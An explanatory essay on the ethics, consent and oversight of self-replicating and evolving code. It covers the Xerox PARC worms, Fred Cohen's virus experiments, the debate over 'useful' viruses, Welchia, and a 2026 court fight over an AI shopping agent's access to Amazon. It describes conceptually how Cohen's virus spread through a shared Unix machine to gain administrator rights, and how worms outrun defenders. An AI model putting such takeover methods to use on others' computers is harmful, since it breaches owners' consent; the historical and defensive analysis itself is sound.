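# Research ethics and oversight for self-replicating and evolving code on shared computers

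## Why code that copies itself raises questions of permission

Self-replicating code is any program that makes working copies of itself, on one machine or across several. Researchers have run such programs on shared computers since about 1980, when engineers at the Xerox PARC laboratory built programs that moved from machine to machine doing useful work. Others have since bred programs that change from one generation to the next, spread large calculations over volunteers' home computers and, by 2026, set AI systems to work on other people's websites. In nearly all of this work, the person who starts the program is using someone else's computer.

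Medical research has a settled procedure for getting permission. A researcher writes down what the study will do, an ethics review board (called an institutional review board, or IRB, in the United States) reviews the plan before the study starts, and each participant agrees or declines. This works because the researcher can say in advance who the participants will be, and because the study follows the plan the board reviewed. Code that copies itself may reach computers whose owners the researcher could not identify in advance, and it may not behave as the plan described.

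### The programs in question

The simplest self-replicating code is a short script that writes its own text into a second file and then starts that file. It can do this without leaving the machine. Spafford's *The Internet Worm Incident*, an account of a program that disrupted the internet in November 1988, defines a worm, by contrast, as a program that runs independently and sends a fully working version of itself to other machines. Slammer, a worm that spread in January 2003, arrived at a database server as a single packet of data, and the server then began sending the same packet to other addresses.

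Spafford defines a virus as code that adds itself to other programs and runs only when somebody runs them. A virus inside a spreadsheet program, for example, can copy itself into more programs each time an accountant opens it. How fast a virus spreads therefore depends partly on how often people run infected programs, whereas a worm can spread without anyone opening a program.

Neither definition mentions purpose. In 1988 some people wanted to keep the word "worm" for harmless programs, since the Xerox worms had been useful. Spafford objected that intent and effect are too hard to judge to base names on. Official usage is less neutral. The glossary of NIST, the US standards agency, has an entry for *virus* that includes a definition beginning with "malicious software". Spafford's usage suits questions of permission better, because a well-meant program takes up a stranger's computer in the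 same way as a hostile one.

The same NIST definition allows for a "possibly changed copy", and the computer scientist Fred Cohen wrote of a "possibly evolved copy" in the 1980s. Evolving code relies on these changes. Copies vary, some process selects among them, and after enough rounds the running version is one that nobody wrote. Suppose a programmer makes a hundred copies of a sorting program, alters one random instruction in each, keeps the ten fastest that still sort correctly, and repeats this a thousand times. A reviewer who read only the original program would not have seen the code this process produces.

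Researchers often keep such programs inside a virtual machine, a computer simulated in software. One definition in NIST's *Virtual Machine (VM)* is software that lets a single host run one or more guest operating systems. A student with a Mac might run Windows in a virtual machine, infect it with an old virus, watch what happens and then delete the virtual machine. This is a form of containment, meaning technical limits on where code can run, what it can reach and how far it can spread. The containment is only as reliable as the simulator, and a worm can still get out if the virtual machine is connected to the internet.

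An AI agent is software in which an AI model chooses and carries out actions on computers with little step-by-step human direction. One example is the shopping assistant in Comet, a web browser from the company Perplexity. According to *Ninth Circuit Addresses CFAA and Agentic AI Tools in Groundbreaking Decision* (2026), by the law firm Wilson Sonsini, when a user asks for an item on Amazon, the assistant sends pictures of the browser window to Perplexity's servers, which send back instructions on where to go next. The assistant does not copy itself, but like the other programs, it acts on a computer whose owner did not start the program.

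### What copying changes

An ordinary experiment on borrowed computers is easy to describe to a reviewer. The operator (the person or organisation that starts the program) names ten machines, asks each owner for permission, and can switch the program off on every machine. If the program has a fault, it stays on those machines.

Copying a program also copies its faults. The part of the Slammer worm that picked addresses to attack contained two small mistakes, a wrong constant and a wrong logical instruction. *The Spread of the Sapphire/Slammer Worm* (Moore, Paxson and colleagues, 2003) reports that, as a result, each copy worked through a list much shorter than the full range of internet addresses. The copies started from different points, so together they still covered the whole range, but the error made infected machines harder to count. With earlier worms, researchers could watch one large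 block of addresses and list every machine that probed it. Many machines running Slammer never probed the watched blocks.

Suppose an operator adds a safety feature to make a program quit after an hour, but gets the time comparison backwards. An ordinary program would leave one runaway process to kill, but if the program copies itself, every copy has the same bug. A stop mechanism therefore has to halt every running copy without relying on the copies' own code, for instance by cutting their network connections from outside.

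The operator also cannot set in advance how many hosts the program will reach. A host is any computer or online platform on which someone else's program runs. Slammer reached at least 75,000 machines, and the Code Red worm of 2001 reached almost 360,000 in fourteen hours. Both totals depended largely on how many machines had the flaw that the worm exploited. An operator who wants permission must know whom to ask, but with an unconfined worm the operator can learn this only after the program has arrived, and may never learn it.

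The hardest part is how fast the copies multiply. If a program starts as one copy and doubles in number every ten minutes, there are 2^(*t*/10) copies after *t* minutes, which is 64 after one hour, 4,096 after two and 262,144 after three. At any moment half the copies are less than ten minutes old, so a list of affected machines that is ten minutes out of date omits half of them. If a clean-up removes all but one of 4,096 copies, there will be 4,096 again two hours later.

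Now suppose the operator notices something wrong at the start and asks a reviewer who needs a day to answer. The formula gives 2^144 copies after 24 hours, a number with 44 digits. Obviously the program will have run out of computers long before. Moore, Shannon and colleagues, in *Internet Quarantine*, described this levelling off with an equation from the study of epidemics:

d*i*/d*t* = β*i*(1 − *i*)

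Here *i* is the share of vulnerable machines that already run the worm, and β is the rate at which one copy contacts vulnerable machines. While *i* is small, it grows exponentially. As *i* approaches 1, most contacts reach machines that already have a copy. If the ten-minute program starts among 360,000 vulnerable machines, the equation predicts that it will be on half of them after about three hours and five minutes and on 99 per cent after about four hours and ten minutes, almost twenty hours before the reviewer answers.

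Moore and colleagues also worked out how quickly a defence would have to act. They simulated a worm like Code Red, with each copy trying ten random addresses a second, and assumed, in the defenders' favour, that every other computer learned of each infection at the same moment. Blocking infected machines one at a time kept the worm below 1 per cent of vulnerable hosts only if each machine was blocked within 20 minutes of infection. A copy needs about that long, on average, to find one of the 360,000 vulnerable machines among about 4.3 billion possible addresses. If defenders block copies faster than that, each copy infects fewer than one other machine on average, and the spread dies out.

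A filter that recognised the worm's content did better, giving defenders two hours to respond, because one captured copy was enough to block all the others. That advantage depends on the copies being alike. Moore and colleagues pointed out that a worm that keeps changing its form could, in the extreme, require a new signature for every infected machine, which would return defenders to blocking machines one at a time. Evolving code would therefore reduce the time they have to respond from two hours towards 20 minutes.

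Human administrators have responded too slowly to contain fast-spreading worms. The Code Red outbreak showed that they could not routinely intervene within 24 hours, and they took sixteen days to remove the flaw from most hosts. Slammer spread even faster, doubling every 8.5 seconds at first and reaching more than 90 per cent of vulnerable machines within ten minutes. Many sites were filtering its traffic within an hour, which eased congestion on the network, but by then the worm had infected almost every vulnerable machine.

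Hostile worms such as Code Red were written to spread as fast as possible, and a research program can be far slower. Even so, self-copying code can spread too quickly for a slow reviewer to help once it has started, so the review has to come first. The approval has to set limits on spread and name somebody who may stop the program without further approval. It should also allow for the code spreading faster than average. In simulations, a worm like Code Red reached an average of 55 per cent of vulnerable machines after four hours, but more than 80 per cent in the worst 5 per cent of runs.

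An AI agent that runs as a single copy doesn't have the doubling problem. Its difficulty is closer to that of evolving code, because the operator approves a task but the model chooses the steps.

### Who might be asked

The owner, administrator and user of a home computer may be the same person. In a university laboratory, the university owns the workstation, an administrator decides what may run on it and can shut it down, and a doctoral student uses it every day. The university can legally permit someone else's program to run there and may never notice it. The student has no power to permit anything but bears most of the harm, and will lose a night's results if the program slows the workstation too much.

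Self-replicating code can also affect outsiders who share the network. The Slammer worm carried no instruction to damage anything, but by flooding connections it caused cancelled flights, cash machine failures and interference with elections. *The Spread of the Sapphire/Slammer SQL Worm*, a set of slides on the outbreak, also lists effects on the emergency-call system in Bellevue, Washington, and notes that whole sites lost their connections when only a few of their machines had the worm. The passengers and callers had no part in running those machines, and no operator could have listed these people beforehand.

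*The Menlo Report* (Dittrich, Kenneally and colleagues, 2012), a set of ethical principles for computer research, asks researchers to consider people who are affected by a study but are not its subjects. It accepts that asking everyone for permission is sometimes impossible, as with the owners of hundreds of thousands of hijacked home computers. A network's owner may then be able to consent on its customers' behalf. This is practical but much weaker than asking the customers, because a network company has its own business to protect and has no right to consent for people on other networks.

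### Consent and authorisation

Consent is informed agreement by the people whose machines, data or work are affected. *The Menlo Report* divides it into three parts: the researcher gives notice of the risks, the person understands them, and the person agrees freely and can withdraw without penalty. Consent to one use does not cover another, and one member of a group cannot consent for the rest. Authorisation is permission that is valid under the law or a host's rules. A researcher may have it without the consent of everyone affected.

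*Facebook, Inc. v. Power Ventures, Inc.* is an example of consent without authorisation. According to FindLaw's text of the case, the company Power Ventures used Facebook members' accounts to send messages promoting its own site. The members had agreed to this by clicking a button marked "Yes, I do!", Courthouse News reported. Facebook sent Power a letter telling it to stop and blocked its internet address, but Power carried on. The appeals judges found that Power had not deceived the members, but that by continuing after the letter it had broken the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main US law against unauthorised access to computers.

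Researchers can have authorisation to use a computer without the consent of the people who work on it. For example, a university's rules might allow its computing service to run programs on laboratory workstations overnight. The service would have authorisation for every machine, but a student whose simulation slowed down would not have agreed to anything. Conversely, a study can be excused from obtaining consent and still lack authorisation. Under US rules, a review board may waive consent for a study of minimal risk, but Dittrich, Kenneally and colleagues warned that the waiver may leave the researcher legally exposed where a statute requires the system owner's permission.

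With AI agents, it is not obvious whose authorisation matters. In March 2026 a US district judge found it likely that Perplexity's assistant entered Amazon accounts with the user's permission but without Amazon's authorisation, Courthouse News reported. On 4 August an appeals court threw out her order. It held that the user is the one who gains access to Amazon's computers, with the assistant as a tool, because Perplexity's own servers never communicate directly with Amazon's. Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent 'Access' to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* (2026) contrasts this with the Power case, in which the company's own systems had caused messages to go out directly. The appeals court left its ruling in place in September, according to MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026). But the judges limited the ruling to the meaning of "access" in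 the anti-hacking statutes and left open whether Amazon could sue on other grounds. Amazon's lack of consent was never at issue, since it had tried to block the assistant and had written to demand that it stop.

### Questions to put to each case

The programs of the past 45 years differ widely in size and purpose, and the people who ran them had very different ideas of what they owed to others. Asking the same six questions about each case makes them easier to compare.

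1. Who agreed, and to what? An owner who lends idle time at night has not agreed to a program that is still running at nine in the morning.
2. What confined the code? The limit might be a virtual machine, a list of permitted hosts or a cap on the number of copies. A promise by the operator to be careful is not containment.
3. Who reviewed the plan before it started, and could that person have refused?
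4. Who watched the program run, and could they see every copy?
5. Who could stop it, how quickly, and did the method depend on the program working properly?
6. What happened, both to the machines in the plan and to people who had never heard of it?

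## The Xerox PARC worm programs, 1978 to 1982

In the late 1970s John Shoch and Jon Hupp, at the Xerox Palo Alto Research Center (PARC) in California, wrote programs that spread through their building at night, using computers their colleagues had left idle. They called the programs worms, after the "tapeworm" in John Brunner's novel *The Shockwave Rider* (1975), which nobody can kill without demolishing the network. In *The "Worm" Programs*, Shoch and Hupp (1982) explain how they built the worms, what they used them for, and how one small worm crashed about 100 machines overnight. They do not date the accident. Hiltzik's history of PARC, *Dealers of Lightning* (1999), places it in 1978. An early version of Shoch and Hupp's account, *Notes on the "Worm" programs*, dates from May 1980.

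PARC had more than 100 Altos, a personal computer it had designed. A local network called Ethernet connected them to each other and to shared printers and file servers. Xerox owned all of this equipment, and PARC's networking software joined the company's local networks across the United States into one corporate network, according to the Computer History Museum's *A Backup of Historical Proportions*. An Alto had memory for only one program at a time, so people tended to close their work before going home (Cox, 2008, *Worms and Distributed Computations*). At night many Altos did nothing but test their own memory chips.

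Shoch wanted these idle machines for his doctoral research at Stanford on how a network behaves under heavy load. Hiltzik writes that Shoch and Hupp first did the work by hand. They spent hours one evening loading a program into 100 Altos, let it flood the network for ten minutes from midnight, and then went round all the offices again to collect the results. To avoid repeating this, Shoch wrote a program that loaded the machines over the network from one central point, and then realised that each machine could load others itself.

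### How a worm spread and withdrew

Shoch and Hupp called each running copy of the program a segment. A worm was a group of segments, each on a different Alto. In the simplest design, every segment carried the total number of segments the worm should have. A person started the first segment in the ordinary way. If the total was three, the worm then had to find two more machines.

1. The segment sent a short query to another Alto to find out whether it was free. It began from its own network address and worked upwards, one address at a time.
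2. If that Alto was running the memory test, the test program replied that the machine was free.
3. The segment asked the Alto to restart from the network. This was a standard procedure in which a machine loaded its program from a server instead of from its own disk, except that here the segment named itself as the source.
4. The Alto requested the file, and the segment sent a copy of the program it was running.
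5. The copy ran some start-up code, for instance to record the address of its new machine, and joined the worm.

The segments of a worm sent each other regular status reports. If one stopped reporting for long enough, the others treated it as failed and removed it from their lists, and one of them looked for a replacement. Each segment reported to all the others, so a round of reports among *n* segments took *n*(*n* − 1) messages, or 6 for a worm of three segments and 9,900 for a worm of 100. Shoch and Hupp found this satisfactory for their many small worms, which needed only three or four machines to survive the loss of one. A job that needed many more machines could use one large worm or several small ones together.

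To give a machine back, a segment restarted it from the network and loaded the memory test, which left the machine idle again. If an Alto crashed during the handover, it had no program running that could receive messages, so nobody could restart it remotely and somebody had to walk over and press the reset switch.

### What the users had agreed to

A worm could not take over an Alto that was running someone's program, because the Alto had no way to interrupt a running program from the network. This also protected calculations that researchers left running overnight. Anyone who found a worm on an Alto could restart the machine and get to work, and the worm would search for another host.

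Shoch and Hupp write that a machine "must willingly accept" the request to restart. In practice, a memory test program accepted it. According to Hiltzik, Shoch asked David Boggs, the colleague who had written the test, to make it reply that the machine was free and restart the machine on request. Boggs agreed at once, as a favour. After that, an idle Alto running the test would accept a worm whether or not its user had heard of the experiment. Users could refuse by leaving another program running, but to do so deliberately they had to know about the worm.

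Shoch and Hupp recognised that they depended on their colleagues' trust. The greatest danger was that a worm could write to a disk left spinning in an idle machine and destroy somebody's work, which they called "a profoundly antisocial act". They therefore left the disk driver, the code that a program uses to read and write a disk, out of every worm, and told users about this. A worm then posed no more risk to a disk than the memory test that already ran every night. They knew of no worm that had tried to write to a local disk.

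Omitting the disk driver gave users a stronger assurance than a promise to be careful. Even a user who thought Shoch was a careless programmer could still believe that a worm without a driver would leave the disk alone. But this protected only the disks in the Altos. A worm could still reach the shared file servers over the network, and one later worm fetched pictures from them.

### The overnight failure

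Early in the experiments, Shoch and Hupp left a small worm running overnight to exercise its control code. It should have occupied only a few machines, but by morning dozens of Altos had crashed. According to Hiltzik, when researchers reset a machine, it worked normally until they left it alone for a few minutes. The memory test then started and reported the machine as free, and the worm loaded a copy of itself, which promptly crashed.

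Shoch and Hupp never established the cause of the crashes. They guessed that a copy had been corrupted while moving between machines, which broke its start-up code. Some segments could still send out copies, but no copy ran long enough to join the worm. The worm therefore stayed below the size set in each segment and kept trying more machines. Only working segments counted towards that size, so it did not limit how many machines the worm could crash.

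The design also made a fault of this kind hard to remove. A new segment normally received a copy of whatever version was already running, which made it easy to pass on work in progress but left the worm with no clean original to restore from.

If the researchers' guess is right, the damage probably did not double at every step as it did with Slammer, because a crashed machine could not infect others. The damage could spread only as fast as the surviving segments worked through the list of addresses, but they had all night, unattended.

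Stopping the worm by hand was hopeless because the building was large, nobody could tell which machines still held live segments, and some machines were in locked rooms. According to Hiltzik, more than a dozen Altos were in third-floor administrative offices whose staff had not yet arrived. Colleagues had woken Shoch, who had barely fallen asleep after working all night, and he and Boggs tried to clear the program from the network. Even when they were sure they had removed it from every Alto, machines kept crashing.

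Shoch and Hupp had built an emergency stop into the worm out of what they describe as an "ill-formed but very real concern" that something like this might happen. From a separate control program, they sent a packet over the network that made every running segment stop, whatever else it was doing. All worm activity ceased, leaving 100 dead machines around the building that someone had to restart. Neither account mentions any lost work.

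The packet reached segments behind locked doors, and nobody had to know where they were. But it was an instruction to the worm's own code, so it worked only because the segments spreading the fault could still carry it out. If the corruption had damaged the code that recognised the packet, Shoch and Hupp would have needed keys to the third floor to stop the machines there. Their mechanism did not meet the standard that stopping a program should not depend on its copies working correctly, although it was far better than having none.

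Programmers on the Arpanet, the forerunner of the internet, had tried a different method of stopping programs some years earlier. Shoch and Hupp describe a program called Creeper, which B. Thomas of the company Bolt Beranek and Newman wrote as a demonstration. It moved from one computer to another, and a later version by R. Tomlinson sometimes copied itself as well. A companion program, Reaper, moved through the network to find copies of Creeper and log them out. This method works without a stop command in the target program, but the second program has to find every copy, and it too is moving between other people's computers.

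### Keeping a worm to its intended size

Shoch and Hupp considered controlling growth the biggest problem in managing a worm. A segment had to infer whether another was still running from whether its status reports arrived, and a report could go missing for several reasons. If the control code reacted too quickly, one lost message could make the worm start a replacement for a segment that was still running. When it reacted too slowly, the worm ran short of machines, and some worms stopped running entirely.

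Shoch and Hupp illustrate the problem with a worm of two segments running at opposite ends of an Ethernet cable. A repeater in the middle of the cable passes signals between the two halves. If someone disconnects the repeater for a while, each segment stops receiving reports from the other, treats it as dead and starts a replacement on its own side of the break, which results in two complete worms. When someone reconnects the repeater, four machines are running a program that should occupy two, even though every segment has followed its rules.

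Similarly, if breaks in the network divide a larger worm of *n* segments into *k* groups, and each group can find enough idle machines, the worm can grow to *kn* segments. A ten-segment worm split into three groups could grow to thirty segments. Pulling out cables is therefore a risky way to stop such a program. Disconnecting a single Alto isolates its segment, but cutting the network in half may leave a full-sized worm on each side.

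A worm can also grow when a connection works in only one direction. One host receives all its reports and treats the worm as complete, while the other receives none and starts looking for a new segment.

Shoch and Hupp made the worms more stable by having the segments exchange more information and check it more carefully. A segment that repeatedly failed to receive reports would shut itself down, because its own connection was probably at fault. This helps when one machine has a bad connection, but only if the segment's code is working.

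The researchers also wrote a program called the "worm watcher" to monitor the local network. If a worm grew beyond certain limits, the watcher could automatically shrink it or shut it down. It also logged changes in the state of individual segments, and the researchers used the log to work out what had gone wrong and when. Shoch and Hupp do not give the limits or explain how the watcher enforced them. The watcher would have been useful on the night of the accident, when the people who could have stopped the worm had gone home. Its main weakness was that it monitored only the local network, while a worm could extend across several.

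After the initial test period the worms ran without faults until someone deliberately stopped them. Some ran for weeks, and one for over a month. Shoch and Hupp describe five applications:

- The existential worm did nothing except keep itself running, although it could display a short message on each machine. Its segments expired after random intervals, which tested how well the worm replaced them.
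- The billboard worm displayed a picture on screens around the building, such as a cartoon to greet people in the morning.
- The alarm clock worm stored a list of wake-up calls on several machines, so that it could telephone a user at the right time even if one machine failed.
- An animation system used worms to gather Altos that drew successive frames of a moving three-dimensional scene, with one machine in charge.
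- A diagnostic worm loaded a test program onto as many as 120 machines, to find pairs that had trouble exchanging data.

If 120 Altos tried to reload the memory test at the same moment after a diagnostic test, they could overwhelm the server that supplied it, and the simple restart procedure did not always recover from errors. So Shoch and Hupp had each machine wait for a roughly random time before restarting.

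### What one employer and one building made easy

Xerox owned the computers and employed both the researchers and the people whose machines they borrowed, so it could authorise the whole experiment by itself. It also stood to gain from the results, since the diagnostic worm tested Xerox's own network. A user with a complaint could walk to Shoch's office. Hiltzik writes that on the morning of the accident, people took an hour or so to suspect a general problem, and then someone remembered that Shoch and Boggs had been working on the network all night. By contrast, the victims of a worm on a public network may never find out who started it.

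It also helped that the Altos were so alike. The idle ones all ran the same memory test, so Boggs could make them available by changing one program. Shoch and Hupp could protect every local disk by leaving out one driver. But the similarity meant a bad copy that crashed one Alto would crash the next one too.

The PARC worms used a restart procedure that a colleague had opened to the researchers, so they did not have to break in. The Morris worm of 1988, by contrast, entered computers through security flaws, as Markoff (1988) reported in *The Computer Jam*. Outside PARC, an operator could not count on strangers' machines running a program that replied to a worm's queries. Someone who wanted to repeat the experiment there would have had to persuade each owner to install such a program, which would have given the owners a reason to ask what it was for.

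### What is known about formal approval

Shoch and Hupp mention no committee, manager or written permission in connection with the worms. Hiltzik reports that Shoch gathered a stack of "provisional clearances and approvals" before he began his network experiments, but he describes these as a way to make sure that Shoch could publish the results. Shoch did not want to finish a doctoral thesis and then learn that it was a trade secret. To protect its inventions, Xerox had assigned a full-time patent lawyer to PARC by 1973, and its lawyers had to check technical papers before researchers could submit them to journals.

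People at Xerox therefore knew that Shoch was studying the network, and they may have known that he meant to overload it. Neither account mentions anyone assessing what a self-copying program might do to other people's computers, or anyone whose job was to refuse permission. The clearances may not have covered the worm, since Shoch thought of it only after he had obtained them and grown tired of loading machines by hand. A manager could have approved it in conversation without leaving a record.

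In both accounts, the researchers devised the safeguards themselves. They left out the disk driver and built the stop packet before the accident, and they describe the worm watcher as one of their improvements to the control system. Neither account mentions an inquiry or any new rule from Xerox after 100 of its computers crashed.

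## Fred Cohen's virus experiments and the argument over useful viruses

In November 1983 Fred Cohen, a graduate student at the University of Southern California (USC), asked to test a virus on a computer shared by a department. He got permission within a week but lost it after he announced the results. Unlike the Xerox engineers, Cohen recorded who let him experiment, who refused, and what he thought of the refusals.

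### Five runs on a shared computer

Cohen wanted to show that a virus could take over a computer without exploiting any flaw in its software. On a shared machine, each person had their own files, and a program ran with the rights of whoever started it. A virus inside a popular program would gain the rights of one user after another. Once an administrator ran the program, the virus could control the whole machine.

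Cohen's *Experiments with Computer Viruses* (1984) describes five runs of a virus on a shared VAX 11/750 running Unix. Cohen put the virus into vd, a new program that displayed file structures as diagrams, and announced vd on the system's bulletin board. The virus gained all system rights in under an hour in every run, with an average under 30 minutes and a fastest time under five. Each infection took less than half a second, so nobody noticed the delay.

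Cohen took several precautions:

- He carried out every infection by hand.
- The virus reported its progress and did no damage.
- It left traces, so that it could not spread undetected.
- Access controls restricted the infection process.
- He kept the attack code in separate encrypted segments, so that nobody else could use it.
- After each run he removed the virus from the infected files.

Because Cohen carried out the infections by hand, the virus could not keep spreading unattended, as the Xerox worm had done overnight. But all these precautions depended on Cohen's skill and honesty, and he mentions no independent observer. Zandi's *Computer Virus* (2014), an article from USC's engineering school, adds that Cohen was a systems administrator on the test machine. That would have helped him clean up, but it also means one of the people responsible for protecting the users was running the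 attack.

### What the users knew

Cohen writes that he had the "knowledge and consent of systems administrators" for each experiment. Leonard Adleman, the cryptographer who taught the security class Cohen took and suggested the name "virus", gave more detail to WeLiveSecurity, the blog of the antivirus company ESET. He said he told Cohen repeatedly that a trial was pointless because the attack would obviously work. Cohen insisted, so Adleman asked the chairman of the computer science department, who replied, "Sure, why not?" Neither man mentions an ethics review board.

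According to Adleman, all the department's faculty, students and administrators used that computer. Neither his account nor Cohen's mentions anyone asking their permission. Cohen remarks that the virus infected "even those who knew the attack was taking place", but presumably most people did not know. Adleman remembers that Cohen planned to advertise a program that did something useful, such as organising files, and that people who ran it would give him control of their data.

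The users had therefore agreed to run vd but not the virus. The chairman could authorise an experiment on the department's computer, but he could hardly consent on a student's behalf to someone gaining the power to read her letters or delete her thesis. Cohen wrote in 1984 that he disinfected files so that "no user's privacy would be violated". The 1987 journal version, *Computer Viruses*, describes the clean-up but omits that reason. Removing the virus ended his access, but it could not show users whether he had read any of their files. Nothing in the accounts suggests that he did.

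People who knew about Cohen's attack were caught anyway. This weakens an argument he could have made against warning users, that they might avoid new programs for a week and spoil the experiment. A notice that some new program that month would carry a harmless test virus, with a way to opt out, might have slowed the takeovers without changing the conclusion.

### Permission withdrawn and refused

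After Cohen announced the results, the administrators banned all further security experiments on their system. He called this a "fear reaction" and complained that people chose policy solutions to technical problems. In Dembart's *Attack of the Computer Virus*, a press article about the trials, Cohen said the officials would "rather be paranoid than progressive."

The closest we have to the chairman's own account is Adleman's recollection. Adleman says that when word got out, people began thinking about what such programs could do, and the chairman wanted no more experiments on his computer. An administrator had good reasons to stop them, though the chairman may well have acted out of fear. The trial had just shown that one student could gain control of everybody's files within minutes, and the department had no defence ready.

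Cohen warned that a virus may be hard to remove from a running system, because an infected program can reinfect one that somebody has just cleaned. He also proved that no program can correctly identify every possible virus. After an experiment, an administrator could check for the virus Cohen described but could not prove that the machine was free of all others.

Another risk was imitation. In *The Usenet Virus*, a message posted from USC, Papa (1988) mentions, without giving dates, that students there had built more than one very similar Unix virus as projects. Jerry Lobel, manager of computer security at Honeywell Information Systems, told Dembart that no responsible expert should even open a public discussion of viruses, because somebody "crazy enough" would try one. Cohen replied that it was better for a friendly person to find the problem first and help fix it.

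The ban is harder to justify where it covered defensive research. Cohen had planned to add traces that could track viruses and to test improvements to passwords. Neither required a virus to spread through anyone's files, and one might have expected a chairman worried about viruses to want both.

Cohen next sought permission to experiment on three other operating systems and on a network that linked several of them. He offered to let systems programmers and security officers observe and oversee all of the work. His request was denied after several months. The site's security officer had opposed the experiments throughout and "would not even read any proposals". Administrators also refused to release activity logs with sensitive details removed or have their own programmers add traces.

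Cohen had reason to complain, because a security officer who won't read a proposal cannot tell whether the experiment is dangerous. But while the negotiations continued, he and others developed and tested prototype viruses for the three systems. These prototypes could spread from one user's files to another's. He does not say whose computers they used or who gave permission. Anyone who heard about the prototypes might have doubted that a refusal would stop the work.

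Cohen concluded that bans restrain only trustworthy people, since anyone who wants to do damage will ignore them. This is a good argument for doing the research somewhere, but it does not oblige a department to lend its shared computer. Refusals did hinder research. *Decades after creation, viruses defy cure* (Lemos, 2003) reports that the National Science Foundation, a US government funding agency, later turned down Cohen's request for money to study countermeasures. By his account, it said the subject "wasn't of current interest".

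### The Univac trial

One private company did agree. Negotiations over its Univac 1108, a large computer, began in March 1984. The company accepted the idea within hours, but settling the arrangements took months, and Cohen got two weeks on the machine in July. According to Dembart, the operators asked Cohen not to name the company.

The 1108's security followed the Bell-LaPadula model, a set of rules that military systems use to keep secret information from people with lower clearance. The rules restrict the flow of information to lower security levels but allow it to flow to higher ones, and a virus can travel with it. Cohen had never used an 1108, and the programmer who helped him had not used one for five years. They produced their first infection after 18 hours at the machine. After 26 hours, they showed about ten administrators, programmers and security officers a virus that moved from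 a lower security level to a higher one.

The company had set the computer aside for the experiment, with one system disk, one terminal, one printer and accounts used only for this purpose. The virus infected one file at a time, taking about 20 seconds for each, so the audience could follow it. If Cohen had made a mistake, the virus could not have reached any other user's work. At USC, a similar mistake could have spread a virus through an entire department's files. The Univac trial also solved the problem of consent, because everyone it could affect had agreed to it.

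To study how fast a virus spreads among ordinary users, Cohen needed data from a machine they used. In August 1984 he got permission to record how users of a VAX Unix system shared programs, and he used the records to estimate where a virus would spread. He gives results for two systems. On one, a virus could have spread from an administrator's account to 78 other users on average, and from an ordinary user's account to 24.

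Cohen's summary gives an average takeover time of 30 minutes, much the same as with the real virus at USC, although the estimates ranged from 30 seconds to 48 hours. The records also showed that a few people did most of the sharing and that administrators tended to try new programs as soon as somebody announced them. He suggested that administrators use separate accounts for their everyday work. He thus estimated the danger and proposed a remedy without infecting anyone's files. Recording who shares with whom raises a smaller privacy problem, and he does not say whether the users knew about the recording either.

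### The case for useful viruses

Cohen did not think all viruses were harmful. His 1987 paper describes one that would look for uninfected programs, ask the user's permission and then compress them. He estimated that it could save more than half the disk space programs occupied, but there would be a delay whenever somebody ran one. In 1991 he made a longer case for "maintenance viruses", which would copy themselves around a network and do chores such as deleting old files. He argued in Alive's *Interview with Fred Cohen* that they did only what people would otherwise have to do by hand.

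According to IT World Canada's *Viruses*, Cohen also imagined programs that would find idle computers, copy themselves in huge numbers and work together on very large problems. The Xerox worms did something similar in one building.

The antivirus researcher Vesselin Bontchev, then at the University of Hamburg, asked members of an online forum about viruses why they disliked the idea. He sorted their answers into twelve objections in *Are "Good" Computer Viruses Still a Bad Idea?*, a paper that the web page *Are There Good Viruses?* dates to a 1994 conference:

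1. The author cannot control where a virus goes. It may reach computers on which nobody tested it, including models that did not exist when the author wrote it.
2. Antivirus software cannot easily tell a good virus from a bad one, and a false alarm wastes as much of a user's time as a real infection.
3. Each copy takes up disk space, memory and processing time.
4. An author who discovers a bug has almost no way to recall or repair every copy.
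5. Some programs check themselves for changes and refuse to run after a virus has altered them. A virus that asks permission first can interrupt urgent work, such as a hospital computer's control of life-critical equipment.
6. An ordinary program could do the same job without the risks of copying.
7. It is unethical to change other people's data without authorisation, and in many countries illegal.
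8. A changed program may lose its technical support. One visually impaired lawyer relied on software that enlarged his documents, and its maker refused to help him until he had removed a virus.
9. An attacker can add harmful code to a useful virus and let it carry that code to other machines.
10. Irresponsible virus writers can use the idea as an excuse. Bontchev complained that they already quoted Cohen.
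11. People stop trusting a computer that they feel they no longer control.
12. The word "virus" has such a bad name that people will reject any program that bears it.

Bontchev thought the last two were largely misunderstandings that a designer would have to work around. The objection that ordinary programs could do the same job is much more damaging to Cohen's examples. An ordinary program can compress files without leaving a copy of itself in each one, and an administrator can schedule a clean-up program on every machine, so the network carries no extra copies.

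Cohen's maintenance virus answered several of the objections. It ran only on machines where the administrator had placed a special file as an invitation, shut down if that file was removed, and changed no other programs. Bontchev gave Cohen credit for this but pointed out that the virus had no secure way to prove its identity. An attacker could edit a copy to remove the invitation check and add something harmful.

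Bontchev proposed a stricter arrangement. An administrator who wanted a particular self-copying program would publish an invitation with a digital signature, a cryptographic proof of who sent it. The program would have to prove its identity before it could install itself, and by default it would not be installed. The administrator could later send it a signed instruction to stop. This arrangement handles permission well, but the stop instruction works only if the program carries it out.

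Signatures are also hard to combine with evolving code. Dibbell (1995), in *Viruses Are Good for You*, describes a version of Cohen's maintenance system in which the programs randomly changed how they searched for files to delete, and the least wasteful versions survived. A signature on the original program would not cover its descendants, so someone would have to inspect and sign each new version.

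Bontchev's own example of success was an antivirus program that copied updates of itself to computers as they logged in to a company's network. It told users what it was about to do, and anyone who refused lost access to the network. This is closer to authorisation by the network's owner than to free consent, since employees who need the network for their jobs can hardly refuse. WeLiveSecurity's *The Good Virus* (2011) observed that antivirus updates had come to work similarly. Bontchev admitted that few people would call such a program a virus. It also needs little of a virus's ability to spread.

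Good software distribution gives people choices and lets them uninstall a program. Schneier (2008) argued in *Benevolent Worms* that each of these features makes a worm spread less well, and that the features that help it spread make it worse for the people whose machines it reaches. Cohen offered $1,000 for the first clearly useful virus, and *Are There Good Viruses?* reports that he had not paid it.

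### Welchia and clean-up by court order

In August 2003 somebody released Welchia, a worm intended to be useful, on the public internet without asking anyone. It entered Windows computers through the same security flaw as Blaster, a harmful worm that had appeared a week earlier, and tried to delete Blaster and install Microsoft's patch. Seltzer (2008), in *Good Worms Are a Bad Idea*, calls Welchia the most famous attempt at a useful worm.

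Welchia sent out so many messages in search of more machines that it clogged networks, including those of people whose computers did not need the patch. Two years later, engineers on the network operators' mailing list NANOG (2005) recalled that it had increased their customers' traffic, and they saw little good in it. One objected that it was unauthorised and that patches can have bad side effects. A hospital, for instance, might delay a patch until it has checked that its equipment will still work. It could not refuse a patch installed by Welchia, and the worm's anonymous author was not available to help if something broke.

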